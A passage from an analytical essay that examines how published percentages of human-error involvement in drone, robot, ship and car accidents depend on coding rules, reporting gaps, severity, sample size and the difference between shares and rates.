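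The likely reason is that Williams gave each Pioneer accident a single label, although some of his Hunter accidents had two. His Pioneer totals are 156 for aircraft failure, 68 for human factors, and 5 each for maintenance, enemy action and unknown causes, which add up to exactly 239. If a crew responded poorly to an engine failure, he would therefore have counted the accident only as an aircraft failure. He had little choice, given the Navy's brief descriptions.

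Seagle also looked for human contributions behind mechanical and electrical failures. According to Ferguson, he found an unsafe act in 52 of the 203 mishaps and unsafe supervision in 54. Counting only the unsafe acts brings his share down to 26 percent, close to Williams's 28 percent. The similarity makes sense because most of Williams's 68 accidents were landing and take-off errors, which are unsafe acts.

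Some later accounts give 51 percent for Seagle's study, but 88 human-factors mishaps out of 203 is 43 percent. The higher figure would require more human-factors mishaps or a smaller total. For example, excluding about 30 mishaps with unclear causes would reduce the total to about 172 and give 51 percent.

More detailed accident reports probably account for much of Ferguson's 59 percent. Until fiscal 1993 the Pioneer was outside the Navy's aviation safety programme, and its reports normally named one cause, such as pilot error or mechanical failure, with little explanation. After that, investigators also had to describe contributing factors, so Ferguson limited his detailed analysis to the later reports.

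A rough subtraction shows how large this effect may have been. If all of Ferguson's 93 mishaps had also been in Seagle's 203, the remaining 110 would be the earlier ones, and 33 of them (30 percent) would have involved human factors. The subtraction is inexact because Ferguson's set runs a year later and the two men coded separately. Even so, the share apparently doubled at about the time investigators began writing fuller reports, so the increase is not evidence that crews became worse. The 62 percent also comes mostly from those fuller reports, and from coders who counted all four levels of HFACS.

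### Severity and the services

The Army figures from the same years agree much more closely. Manning and colleagues found human error in 32 percent of accidents. Williams's Hunter and Shadow accidents together give 20 of 56, or 36 percent. Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable report 20 of 51 for the Army, or 39 percent. Williams searched the same Army database as Manning and colleagues, so some agreement is unsurprising.

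Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable, however, found human factors in 34 of 43 Air Force mishaps, or 79 percent, about twice the Army's share. Air Force crews may have made more mistakes, particularly as they landed the Predator by hand. But the accidents also differed in severity. Investigators examine severe accidents more closely, so they are more likely to find a human contribution. The Predator accidents in Williams's study were all Class A, whereas only 3 of the 56 Army accidents in Manning and colleagues' study were, and the average cost was about $246,000.

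Separating the effect of severity from the other differences requires comparing the share of accidents attributed to human error in Class A with the share in Class C, for the same aircraft and service. Feltman and colleagues break down only the 69 human-error accidents by class, and the comparison also requires a breakdown of the other 219.

The data show that some mistakes lead to more severe accidents than others. Poor planning or lost awareness of the aircraft's position contributed to 13 accidents, often flights into mountains in Afghanistan, and 11 of these were Class A or B. Six of the seven fuelling accidents were only Class C. A study limited to severe accidents would therefore include many planning errors and hardly any fuelling errors. The 11 Class A accidents were 16 percent of the 69 but accounted for about $51 million of the $73 million in damage.

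### What 8 out of 12 can show

Williams's Predator figure of 67 percent is 8 accidents out of 12. If human factors contributed to half of all Predator accidents in the long run, a sample of 12 would still include 8 or more such accidents by chance about one time in five.

A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of long-run shares that fit the data reasonably well. If n is the number of accidents and p the observed share, one standard formula for its two ends is

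(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For 8 out of 12 it gives about 39 to 86 percent, so the true share could have been below half or above four-fifths.

| Study | Accidents counted | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams, Predator | 8 of 12 | 67% | 39–86% |
| Nullmeyer and colleagues, 1997–2003 | 6 of 15 | 40% | 20–64% |
| Nullmeyer and colleagues, 2004–2006 | 11 of 15 | 73% | 48–89% |
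| Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable | 133 of 221 | 60% | 54–66% |
| Feltman and colleagues | 69 of 288 | 24% | 19–29% |

Operator-error mishaps rose from 6 out of 15 to 11 out of 15, but a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in seven if nothing had changed. Data from more accidents later strengthened the case for a real increase. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Nullmeyer told a symposium that equipment had been the main problem in data for 1997 to 2006, but that newer data showed a "statistically significant shift" and 83 percent of recent mishaps were due to human error. The magazine does not give the number of mishaps, so the precision of the 83 percent figure is unknown. The interval would be 44 to 97 percent if the figure came from 5 mishaps out of 6, and 64 to 93 percent if it came from 20 out of 24.

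Investigation boards blamed hardware for the Reaper crashes of November 2023 and August 2025, but two accidents are too few to show that operator error is rare. Finding no operator error in either is consistent with its being involved in any long-run share of accidents up to about 66 percent.

The intervals account only for chance. They are valid only if the accidents resemble a random sample of those the fleet might have had and there is an agreed definition of human factors. For the 221 mishaps, the interval is 12 percentage points wide, but the proportion varies by 44 points across the four possible definitions. The definition therefore matters far more than chance in large samples, though both can change the result greatly when there are only a dozen accidents.

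### A share is not a rate

A share of accidents can rise even if operators make no more mistakes than before. If a fleet has h human-caused and m mechanical losses per 100,000 flight hours, then

human share = h / (h + m)

If a fleet loses 10 aircraft to human causes and 40 to mechanical ones, the human share is 20 percent. If better engines and electronics cut the mechanical losses to 10, the human share rises to 50 percent, although operators lose as many aircraft per hour as before. If the operators also improve and lose only 8, the share is still 44 percent. A commander who looked only at this share might order more training even though the crews had improved.

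The share can also stay the same while everything gets worse. If human and mechanical losses both double, the human share does not move.

The Predator's shift may partly reflect more reliable equipment. However, the magazine also reported that the mishap rate was rising, mostly because of human error. If so, operators were losing more aircraft per flight hour, and better equipment cannot fully explain the shift.

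The evidence of a real increase is clearer for the Shadow. Koch reports that human error accounted for 17 percent of Shadow mishaps in fiscal 2016 to 2018 and 40 percent in fiscal 2019 to 2021. Flight hours fell from 77,286 in fiscal 2017 to about 30,700 in fiscal 2021, while the rate of Class B and C mishaps nearly doubled.

Suppose the overall rate went from 10 to 20 mishaps for the same number of hours. Human-error mishaps would rise from 1.7 to 8, nearly five times as many, and other mishaps from 8.3 to 12, an increase of just under half. This estimate is rough because the rate and the shares cover slightly different years and possibly different classes. But the other mishaps did not become rarer, so better equipment cannot explain the higher share.

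Koch blames weak supervision and failure to follow checklists. One crew did not load the terrain data into the control station and flew the aircraft into the ground. Another launched in the wrong flight mode, with the rudder set so that the aircraft pitched down immediately after take-off. The fall in flying may have contributed, since crews who fly less get less practice. Koch gives the percentages without the number of mishaps, so readers cannot tell how much of the jump could be due to chance.

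The other aircraft in Koch's article, the Gray Eagle, is a larger Army drone related to the Predator. Human error accounted for an average of 41 percent of its mishaps over five years. Koch notes that its flight hours fell by 30 percent with "no corresponding reduction in the mishap rate". The rate already accounts for flight hours, so if it stayed level, the number of mishaps also fell by about 30 percent.

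Comparing accident rates also changes which aircraft looks worst. In the study by Feltman and colleagues, the Shadow had 50 of the 69 human-error accidents and the Hunter had 7, but the Hunter had the higher rate, with 1.28 per 10,000 flight hours compared with 1.19 for the Shadow. The Shadow had more accidents mainly because it flew about eight times as many hours as the Hunter. The Gray Eagle's rate was half the Shadow's, at 0.59.

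### Why only 17 percent?

The Defense Department's figure of 17 percent is low compared with crewed aircraft, where human error is usually said to play a part in 70 to 80 percent of accidents. One common explanation is that automation gives drone operators fewer chances to make mistakes. The other is that they make mistakes as often as other pilots, but drones break down so much more often that human error accounts for a small share of accidents.

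Accident rates per flight hour can test both explanations. Suppose human error causes 80 percent of crewed accidents and 17 percent of drone accidents. Drones and crewed aircraft would then have the same rate of human-error accidents if drones crashed 4.7 times as often overall (0.80 / 0.17). The first explanation requires the overall drone accident rate to be less than 4.7 times the crewed rate, while the second requires it to be about 4.7 times.

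Manning and colleagues cite a 2001 Defense Department estimate that drones had 10 to 100 times the accident rate of crewed aircraft. Human-error accidents would therefore have been about 2 to 21 times as frequent per hour for drones as for crewed aircraft.

The Pioneer's accident rate was even higher. Ferguson gives it as 385 Class A accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with about 2 for crewed naval aircraft. If human error accounted for 17 percent of the Pioneer's accidents, that would be 65 per 100,000 hours, compared with 1.6 for crewed aircraft. The studies of the Pioneer itself attributed a larger share to human error, which would widen the gap.

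According to Tvaryanas and Thompson, in the five years to fiscal 2005 the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 1.6 A-10 attack aircraft. If human error caused only 17 percent of the Predator losses, that would still be 2.4 per 100,000 hours, which is higher than the A-10's loss rate from all causes.

So the first explanation is wrong if it means that automation made human-error accidents rarer per hour than in crewed flying. Automation may still have prevented particular errors, as the Shadow's automatic landings probably did. The second explanation is partly right. Accidents from mechanical failure did outnumber those from human error, but human-error accidents were also more frequent than in crewed aircraft. These comparisons do not show that drone crews were less skilled, because commanders could send a drone where they would not send a pilot, and many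 crews worked with the poor controls described earlier.

The method of counting may explain more than either theory. According to Norris, a department official said that propulsion problems caused most crashes, followed by flight-control problems. That ranking seems to count each accident once, under whatever failed first. If so, an accident in which the crew responded badly to an engine failure would be listed under propulsion. An Israeli study from 2001, which Manning and colleagues also cite, used similar categories and put operator error at about 20 percent.

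Other studies allow a rough check of this idea. Human error was the only cause in 11 percent of the accidents that Manning and colleagues examined, and 24 percent of the 221 mishaps from all services had only human causes. The Defense Department's 17 percent falls between these two figures and is much closer to them than to the 60 percent, though this does not prove how the department counted.

### Combat losses

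A share also depends on whether the total includes aircraft that the enemy shot down. According to Ferguson, the Navy at the time classified a drone lost on a combat mission as a combat loss, not a Class A mishap. Yet the Navy list that Williams received includes 5 mishaps due to enemy action. Removing them raises the share only from 28 percent to 29 percent (68 of 234). The Pioneer rarely met effective enemy fire. In 336 missions during the 1991 Gulf War, anti-aircraft guns hit three Pioneers and destroyed one.

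Whether operator error is measured as a share of accidents or of all losses now matters a great deal for the Reaper. Of the 35 recent losses that Task & Purpose counted, 23 were in combat and 12 were accidents. If, hypothetically, operator error caused 4 of the 12 accidents, it would account for 33 percent of accidents but only 11 percent of all losses. If the enemy shot down another 20 Reapers, the second figure would fall to 7 percent even though the operators' performance had not changed.

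An air force deciding how many Reapers to buy should count all 35, because it has to replace them all. It should use the 12 to judge its crews' safety, preferably divided by flight hours. Some older figures are unsuitable for either purpose. Manning and colleagues repeat a news report that the Air Force had lost half of its Predators since 1994 "due to crashes or enemy fire", without saying how many were lost to each cause.

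It is also hard to tell whether an individual aircraft was a combat loss or an accident. A Reaper that stops transmitting over hostile territory may have been hit, may have had an engine failure, or may have stalled because of a pilot's mistake, and investigators usually cannot reach the wreckage. If 2 of the 23 combat losses had been operator errors, the example above would have 6 operator errors among 14 accidents, raising their share from 33 to 43 percent. The location of a loss is not enough to classify it, because drones also have ordinary accidents in war zones. Of the 69 human-error accidents in the study by Feltman and colleagues, 46 happened in Afghanistan and 6 in Iraq, and the Army recorded all of them as accidents.

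## The published proportions for civil drones, ground robots and vessels

Military mishap files are supposed to include every accident above a set cost. Civil drone records have much larger gaps, because many countries require a report only if somebody is badly hurt, and most civil drone crashes hurt no one.

### Which civil accidents enter the record

The table gives the main reporting rules. *UAV Accident Forensics via HFACS-LLM Reasoning* summarises the US, EU and Australian rules. The UK definitions come from the Civil Aviation Authority's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2026).

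| Rule | Events that count | Typical crash left out |
|---|---|---|
| US, small drones under the Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 | Serious injury, or more than $500 of damage to other people's property | A crash that destroys only the drone |
| EU | A wide range of events if the drone or operation needs a certificate or declaration; otherwise death, serious injury or the involvement of a crewed aircraft | A hobby drone that falls into a field |
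| UK | Accidents, which include serious injury, damage that would need major repair and missing aircraft; and serious incidents, which nearly became accidents | A drone with a broken propeller |
| Australia, most small drones | Death or serious injury | Almost any crash without a victim |

The rules differ most on damage to the drone itself. If a motor fails and a $10,000 drone falls into an empty field, the pilot doesn't have to report the crash under Part 107, but in Britain it counts as an accident. American accident reports therefore overrepresent flights near people and property. Because somebody decided to fly there, these accidents probably involve a questionable human decision more often than crashes in empty fields do.

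In Britain, the CAA notes that deaths outside an aircraft are not always reportable to it, because some workplace accidents go to the Health and Safety Executive instead. This gap matters for drones because everyone they injure is outside the aircraft, although the definition of an accident does cover people the aircraft hits directly.

*Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Safety Occurrences* (2025), an Australian study, cites research by Walton and Henderson, who found that over 85 percent of drone incidents in New Zealand from 2015 to 2022 never reached any reporting system. The most common reason was that the operator did not think the incident was serious enough to report.

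Underreporting on that scale can badly distort a percentage. Suppose that pilots' mistakes cause 400 of 1,000 incidents and technical faults cause the other 600. If pilots report 20 percent of the technical faults but only 7.5 percent of their own mistakes, the regulator receives 120 reports of faults and 30 of mistakes. Pilots' mistakes then appear to cause 20 percent of incidents when they actually cause 40 percent.

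Voluntary reports can also be biased towards human error. In the United States, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot promptly reports it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who has strayed into controlled airspace therefore has more to gain from reporting than one whose motor has failed, which probably raises the share of human error in NASA's files.

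The Pioneer reports suggest that a full investigation is more likely to uncover a human contribution, but few drone accidents receive a full investigation. AAIB (2026) reports 211 new investigations into aircraft of all kinds in 2025, of which 131 were "record only", with no field investigation or full inquiry by correspondence. For drones, such records rely largely on the pilot's account. In one AAIB entry, a drone over Gainsborough "stopped responding to control inputs" and ended up on a roof. The radio may have failed, or the pilot may have flown behind something that blocked the signal.

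Insurance claims probably overstate the share of accidents caused by human error. If a drone fails because of a manufacturing defect, the manufacturer may replace it under warranty, so the owner has no reason to claim. An owner who flies into a tree usually has to rely on insurance.

### Why two studies of civil drones disagree

Wild, Murray and Baxter (2016), in *Exploring Civil Drone Accidents and Incidents to Help Prevent Potential Air Disasters*, collected 152 events from 2006 to 2015, which were all the cases they could find in about 19 public databases. Of these, 74 percent were incidents and 26 percent were accidents. Wild assigned each event to one of four safety issues: human factors, organisation, equipment or environment.

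Wild and colleagues found that equipment problems made up 64 percent of drone events, so human factors made up at most 36 percent. In commercial air transport, human factors made up 75 percent. They concluded that regulators should give airworthiness and radio links at least as much attention as pilot licences. They also warned against dismissing human factors, which account for a high share of airliner events partly because airliner equipment rarely fails.

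The sample is less reliable than the study suggests. The study treats it as effectively random because its ratio of accidents to incidents was almost the same as for commercial air transport. But there is no reason to expect small drones and airliners to have the same ratio, and a biased sample could match it by coincidence. One person coded all the cases, so agreement between coders was not measured. Just under a third of the cases involved a lost communication link, which the study treats as an equipment problem even though pilots can lose a link by flying too far away.

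Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Over a decade of UAV incidents*, found human factors in a higher share of accidents. They used HFACS to code 77 accidents with medium or large drones from the databases of nine investigation organisations, covering 12 years up to 2024. They found at least one human factor in 42 of them, or 55 percent. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 43 to 65 percent.

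Poor decisions were prominent among the unsafe acts. They tended to occur with problems in the technological environment, such as displays and automation, and with adverse mental states. A better display might therefore prevent some of the decisions that the coders counted as errors. The 42 accidents include any that had only a supervisory or organisational factor, so the share with an operator error may be lower than 55 percent.

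Much of the disagreement between the two studies could come from their different counting rules. Suppose that 64 of 100 accidents are mainly due to equipment, 30 to human factors and 6 to weather. If human factors also contributed to 25 of the 64 equipment accidents, they were involved in 55 of the 100. Wild's rule would attribute 64 percent of these accidents to equipment, while Grindley's would attribute 55 percent to human factors.

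The samples also differ. Small drones often have no backup for a failed motor or battery, while larger drones may have spare systems and a control station with its own problems. Wild and colleagues relied heavily on incidents and voluntary reports, while Grindley and colleagues used reports from professional investigators, who are better placed to find a human contribution. Neither study can show how much each difference matters, because neither applied both counting rules to one sample.

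### Bird strikes as human factors

*Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Safety Occurrences* examined 290 reports that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) held for May 2008 to December 2019. One coder judged human factors to be a leading cause in 100 of them (34.5 percent).

That total includes 15 bird strikes and 9 events caused by wind. A coder can classify both as HFACS preconditions, but few readers would count bird strikes as human factors. Without them, the share falls to 29 percent. Only 75 reports (26 percent) contained an unsafe act by the pilot, the figure closest to operator error.

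Pilots misjudged distance in 21 of those 75 cases and became disorientated in one more. Perceptual errors made up 29 percent of unsafe acts, compared with 6 percent for powered aircraft in general. The difference makes sense, because someone standing in a field cannot easily judge how far a distant drone is from a tree. The study recommends training in depth perception. A sensor that stops the drone before a collision might help more, because it would not depend on the pilot's eyesight.

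The coder found no supervisory or organisational causes. The study attributes this to the many one-person businesses in the industry, which is plausible, but investigators examined only 10 of the 290 events and the pilots themselves reported the rest. A pilot who writes a few lines about hitting a tree is unlikely to mention that the company had no training programme. The same research cites an earlier comparison in New Zealand aviation, in which pilots' accounts sometimes contradicted the facts that investigators established.

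### Operator error as the first event

The human share can also depend on the order of events. In *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control*, El Safany and Bromfield (2025) analysed 64 AAIB drone reports from April 2015 to July 2021, 60 of which described a loss of control in flight. They called the first event in each sequence the cause and all later events contributory factors.

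Under that rule, manufacturing failures caused 34 percent of the 64 accidents and operator error only 6 percent, or about 4. Operator error also made up 14 percent of the contributory factors, or about 11 of 81. Even if those 11 all occurred in other accidents, operator error was involved in at most about 15 accidents, or 23 percent.

This rule, which always takes the first event as the cause, is almost the opposite of the gliding-distance rule in the 2005 military study. If a pilot responds badly to an engine failure, the failure still counts as the cause and the poor response only as a contributory factor. The operator will therefore rarely count as the cause, because most emergencies begin before the operator has anything to respond to.

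El Safany and Bromfield also found that in 55 percent of accidents nobody tried to recover the drone, because there was too little time, the pilot had lost sight of it, or no warning had appeared. They recommend more training in handling failures. This could help a pilot who had time but did not recognise the problem, but not one whose drone had lost all power, and the percentage does not separate these cases.

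Private flights made up only 3 percent of the accidents, although far more people fly drones privately. El Safany and Bromfield suspect that many private pilots did not report their crashes. If so, the results are weak evidence about hobbyists, who may well make more mistakes than commercial pilots.

### The insurer's 84 percent

The highest figure comes from the insurer Global Aerospace, which states that human factors play a role in 84 percent of the incidents it has recorded. Simpson (2020) reproduces this statement in *Why Drone Operators Must Train, Think and Act Like Crewed Aircraft Pilots* but gives neither the number of incidents nor the coding rules, so nobody outside the company can check the percentage.

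The article explains that when a drone runs out of power and crashes, Global Aerospace usually blames the operator for not watching the battery. El Safany and Bromfield have a separate category for battery power loss, which caused 14 percent of the accidents they studied. Some of those batteries may have failed without warning and others may have been flat, so each method could misclassify some cases.

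The company also has a commercial interest in persuading customers to train. The claim may still be true, and insurers probably see many small crashes that are never reported to regulators. If Global Aerospace published its crash counts by cause, with flat batteries listed separately, they could be among the most useful data on civil drones.

| Study or claim | Sample | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
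| Wild and colleagues | 152 events, mostly incidents | Human factors as the main issue | At most 36% |
| Grindley and colleagues | 77 accidents with larger drones | Any human factor | 55% |
| *Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Safety Occurrences* | 290 reports, mostly by pilots | Human factors as a leading cause | 34.5% |
| Same study | Same reports | Unsafe act by the pilot | 26% |
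| El Safany and Bromfield | 64 accidents | Operator error as the first event | 6% |
| Global Aerospace, in Simpson | Not published | Any role for human factors | 84% |

### The latest official counts

Official statistics for 2024 and 2025 do not settle how often human error contributes to drone accidents. The CAA counted 39 drone accidents and serious incidents in 2025. Loss of control contributed to 17 of them (44 percent), and system or component failure contributed to 35 percent. The CAA's review gives no share for human error.

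Loss of control is an outcome that a gust, a broken motor or a wrong command can produce. The AAIB's *Annual Safety Review 2024* (2025) explains that the standard international categories mix causes with outcomes. Subtracting the share of accidents attributed to component failure from 100 percent would therefore not give the share caused by human error.

The British total of accidents and serious incidents fell from 130 in 2021 to 60 in 2024 and 39 in 2025, while the number of registrations grew. Drones may have become safer, or pilots may have stopped reporting minor crashes. The CAA received 206 mandatory reports from drone operators in 2025, 9 percent fewer than in 2024, but accidents and serious incidents fell by 35 percent. A general decline in reporting is therefore a less likely explanation for the latest drop, though pilots could still have become less willing to report crashes in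 particular.

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA* reports that the European aviation safety agency recorded no deaths or serious injuries from drones in the EU in 2024. The agency counted seven drone occurrences involving crewed aircraft, one of them an accident. Seven is too few for a useful percentage. The FAA regularly publishes reports of drone sightings, mostly from pilots of crewed aircraft, but a sighting rarely reveals who was flying the drone or why it was there.

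Individual British investigations show how hard it would be to work out what share of these totals involved human error. In March 2025 a Phoenix Wings Orca, a delivery drone, shut down in flight as it approached a landing site next to a hospital in Coventry. The AAIB traced the accident to a software bug combined with a hand controller that a second pilot had left in the "disarm" position at take-off. Either one alone would apparently have been harmless, so anyone assigning a single cause to each accident would have to choose between the bug and the pilot's error.

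Six days earlier, a Tekever AR3 had suddenly pitched down and crashed at Aberporth. According to the AAIB, the manufacturer's safety department concluded that a servo, the small motor that moves a control surface, had probably failed. The aircraft recorded the commands sent to its servos but not the servos' positions. Those records can help show whether the pilot or the autopilot commanded the dive, but investigators could not directly confirm the servo failure without the position data.

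### Ground robots

Robots that search rubble or inspect bombs break down so often that researchers have mostly studied their hardware. In *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (2005), Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy combined ten studies of 15 models of ground robot, including robots at the World Trade Center in 2001 and 13 robots in regular use over two years. The robots ran for an average of 6 to 20 hours between failures.

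The part that failed most often varied between studies. In one, half the failures were in the effectors, the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings, such as tracks and arms. In another, 54 percent were in the control system. Carlson and Murphy also proposed classifying human failures as either design errors or errors in using the robot. They divided errors in use into mistakes, in which the operator chooses the wrong action, and slips, in which the operator carries out the right action badly. But their statistics are about physical failures, so they do not show what share of failures were human.

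Murphy's book *Disaster Robotics* (2014) reviews 34 deployments of ground, air and marine robots at disasters, and attributes roughly half of the failures that ended a robot's mission to human error. This proportion is hard to compare with those in the drone studies because the robots worked in collapsed buildings and mines, often with operators who had never faced such conditions. It is also based on few failures, since there were only 34 deployments. A failure may also mean that a robot got stuck, which no aviation authority would count as an accident.

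A failure rate would be more useful than a proportion to anyone buying such robots. If a robot fails every 10 hours on average and operators cause half the failures, eliminating operator error would raise the average to 20 hours. A rescue team might reasonably spend its money on a second robot rather than on reducing operator error.

### Underwater vehicles and ships

When an underwater vehicle is lost, the evidence is often lost with it. Autosub2, an uncrewed British research submarine, failed to return from beneath an Antarctic ice shelf in February 2005. Radio does not travel far through seawater, so nobody could have taken control. The inquiry could not establish the exact cause, but thought the most likely one was a technical fault introduced during manufacture or assembly. A coder could classify that as a technical failure or as human error by whoever assembled the vehicle, but not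 as operator error.

The loss of the American deep-sea vehicle Nereus is easier to classify. It broke up in May 2014 about 9,900 metres down in the Kermadec Trench, off New Zealand. Its operators at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution concluded that part of it had probably imploded under the pressure. The crew on the surface could not have prevented this. But two well-known losses are too few to give a meaningful percentage, and people are more likely to remember spectacular failures than a vehicle that hit a rock because of a programming mistake.

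For crewless ships, researchers mostly borrow figures from ships with crews. In their review of remote ship operation, Zhang and colleagues repeat an estimate that human error accounts for 89 to 96 percent of collisions. They use it to argue for better displays and clearer automation, but do not test it.

Anita Rothblum gave the same range in a paper on human error written for the US Coast Guard around 2000, taking it from studies of the early 1990s. Rothblum wrote that human error *contributed* to that share of collisions. "Accounts for" is a stronger claim, because it implies that nothing else, such as a steering failure or a badly marked channel, contributed to the same collisions.

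### The origin of "80 percent"

The most common version of the claim is that human error causes 80 percent of all shipping accidents. Companies and researchers often use it to argue that ships without crews would be safer. In *Searching for the Origins of the Myth* (2021), Krzysztof Wróbel of Gdynia Maritime University looked for the source of the number. He found that many authors had cited others who had not collected any accident data. He traced the citations back to older studies that covered different ships and accidents and defined human error in different ways, so they provide no sound basis for a single figure for shipping.

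Even if the 80 percent figure were reliable, it would not show how many accidents removing the crew would prevent, because crews also prevent accidents. A hypothetical fleet has 100 accidents a year, 80 of them caused by its crews. The crews also stop 300 equipment faults a year from becoming accidents, for instance by putting out small fires. If automation eliminates the 80 accidents and handles 90 percent of the 300 faults, the other 30 faults become accidents and the total falls to 50. If it handles only 70 percent, 90 faults become accidents and the total rises to 110.

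Wróbel, Jakub Montewka and Pentti Kujala tried a more direct method in 2017. They read 100 reports on accidents with crewed ships and asked how each would have developed with nobody aboard. They expected fewer collisions and groundings, but worse damage from events such as fires, because nobody would be there to respond. Hindsight can bias such judgements, and the reports could not include new types of accident that crewless ships might have. The method does at least cover what a crew does after something goes wrong, which the 80 percent figure leaves out.

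### What "94 percent" measured

The equivalent claim for roads is that human error causes 94 percent of crashes. It comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sent investigators to 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash, they identified the *critical reason*, meaning the immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable. Santokh Singh's 2015 summary for NHTSA assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94 percent of crashes and to vehicles, the environment and unknown reasons in about 2 percent each.

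The method allowed only one critical reason per crash, usually the last failure in the chain. If a driver comes round a blind bend with a missing warning sign and brakes too late for a queue of traffic, the critical reason is the driver's late reaction, and the missing sign is not counted in the percentage. NHTSA warned in its summary that the critical reason was neither the cause of the crash nor an assignment of fault.

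An automated car also has to avoid the driver's errors without adding its own. The share of crashes it would prevent is

reduction = h·a − n

where h is the share of crashes with a driver's critical error, a is the fraction of those that the automation would avoid, and n is the number of new crashes it would cause, as a share of the old total. With h at 94 percent, a at 60 percent and n at 10 percent, crashes would fall by 46 percent.

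In 2020, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US group funded by insurers, used the same NHTSA survey to estimate how many crashes automated cars would prevent if they saw everything and never got tired or drunk, but otherwise drove like people. They estimated only about a third. Preventing most of the others would require the cars to drive differently from people, for example by slowing down when passengers would rather hurry. A car programmed to always drive cautiously could prevent considerably more than a third. The estimate did not include new kinds of crash.

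There is still a good argument for using the 94 percent figure. An accident usually depends on every cause in a sequence, so a machine that reliably removes the last one can prevent the crash whatever came before. Automatic emergency braking does this when a distracted driver fails to stop, even if the driver was also tired or the road badly designed. The same institute found that the system cut front-to-rear crashes by about half. The low share for vehicle failures also suggests that, in ordinary cars, better brakes and tyres alone would prevent few crashes.

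That argument supports looking for improvements in what drivers do, but estimating the size of the benefit requires crash rates. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per half million miles, so an automated car must handle many situations that drivers already handle well. Waymo's researchers compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. They reported about four-fifths fewer injury crashes. The company studied its own cars, and only in the cities where it operates, but the comparison includes any new crashes that the automation caused. It does not measure the effect of removing people altogether, because Waymo's remote staff still advised the cars in ambiguous situations.
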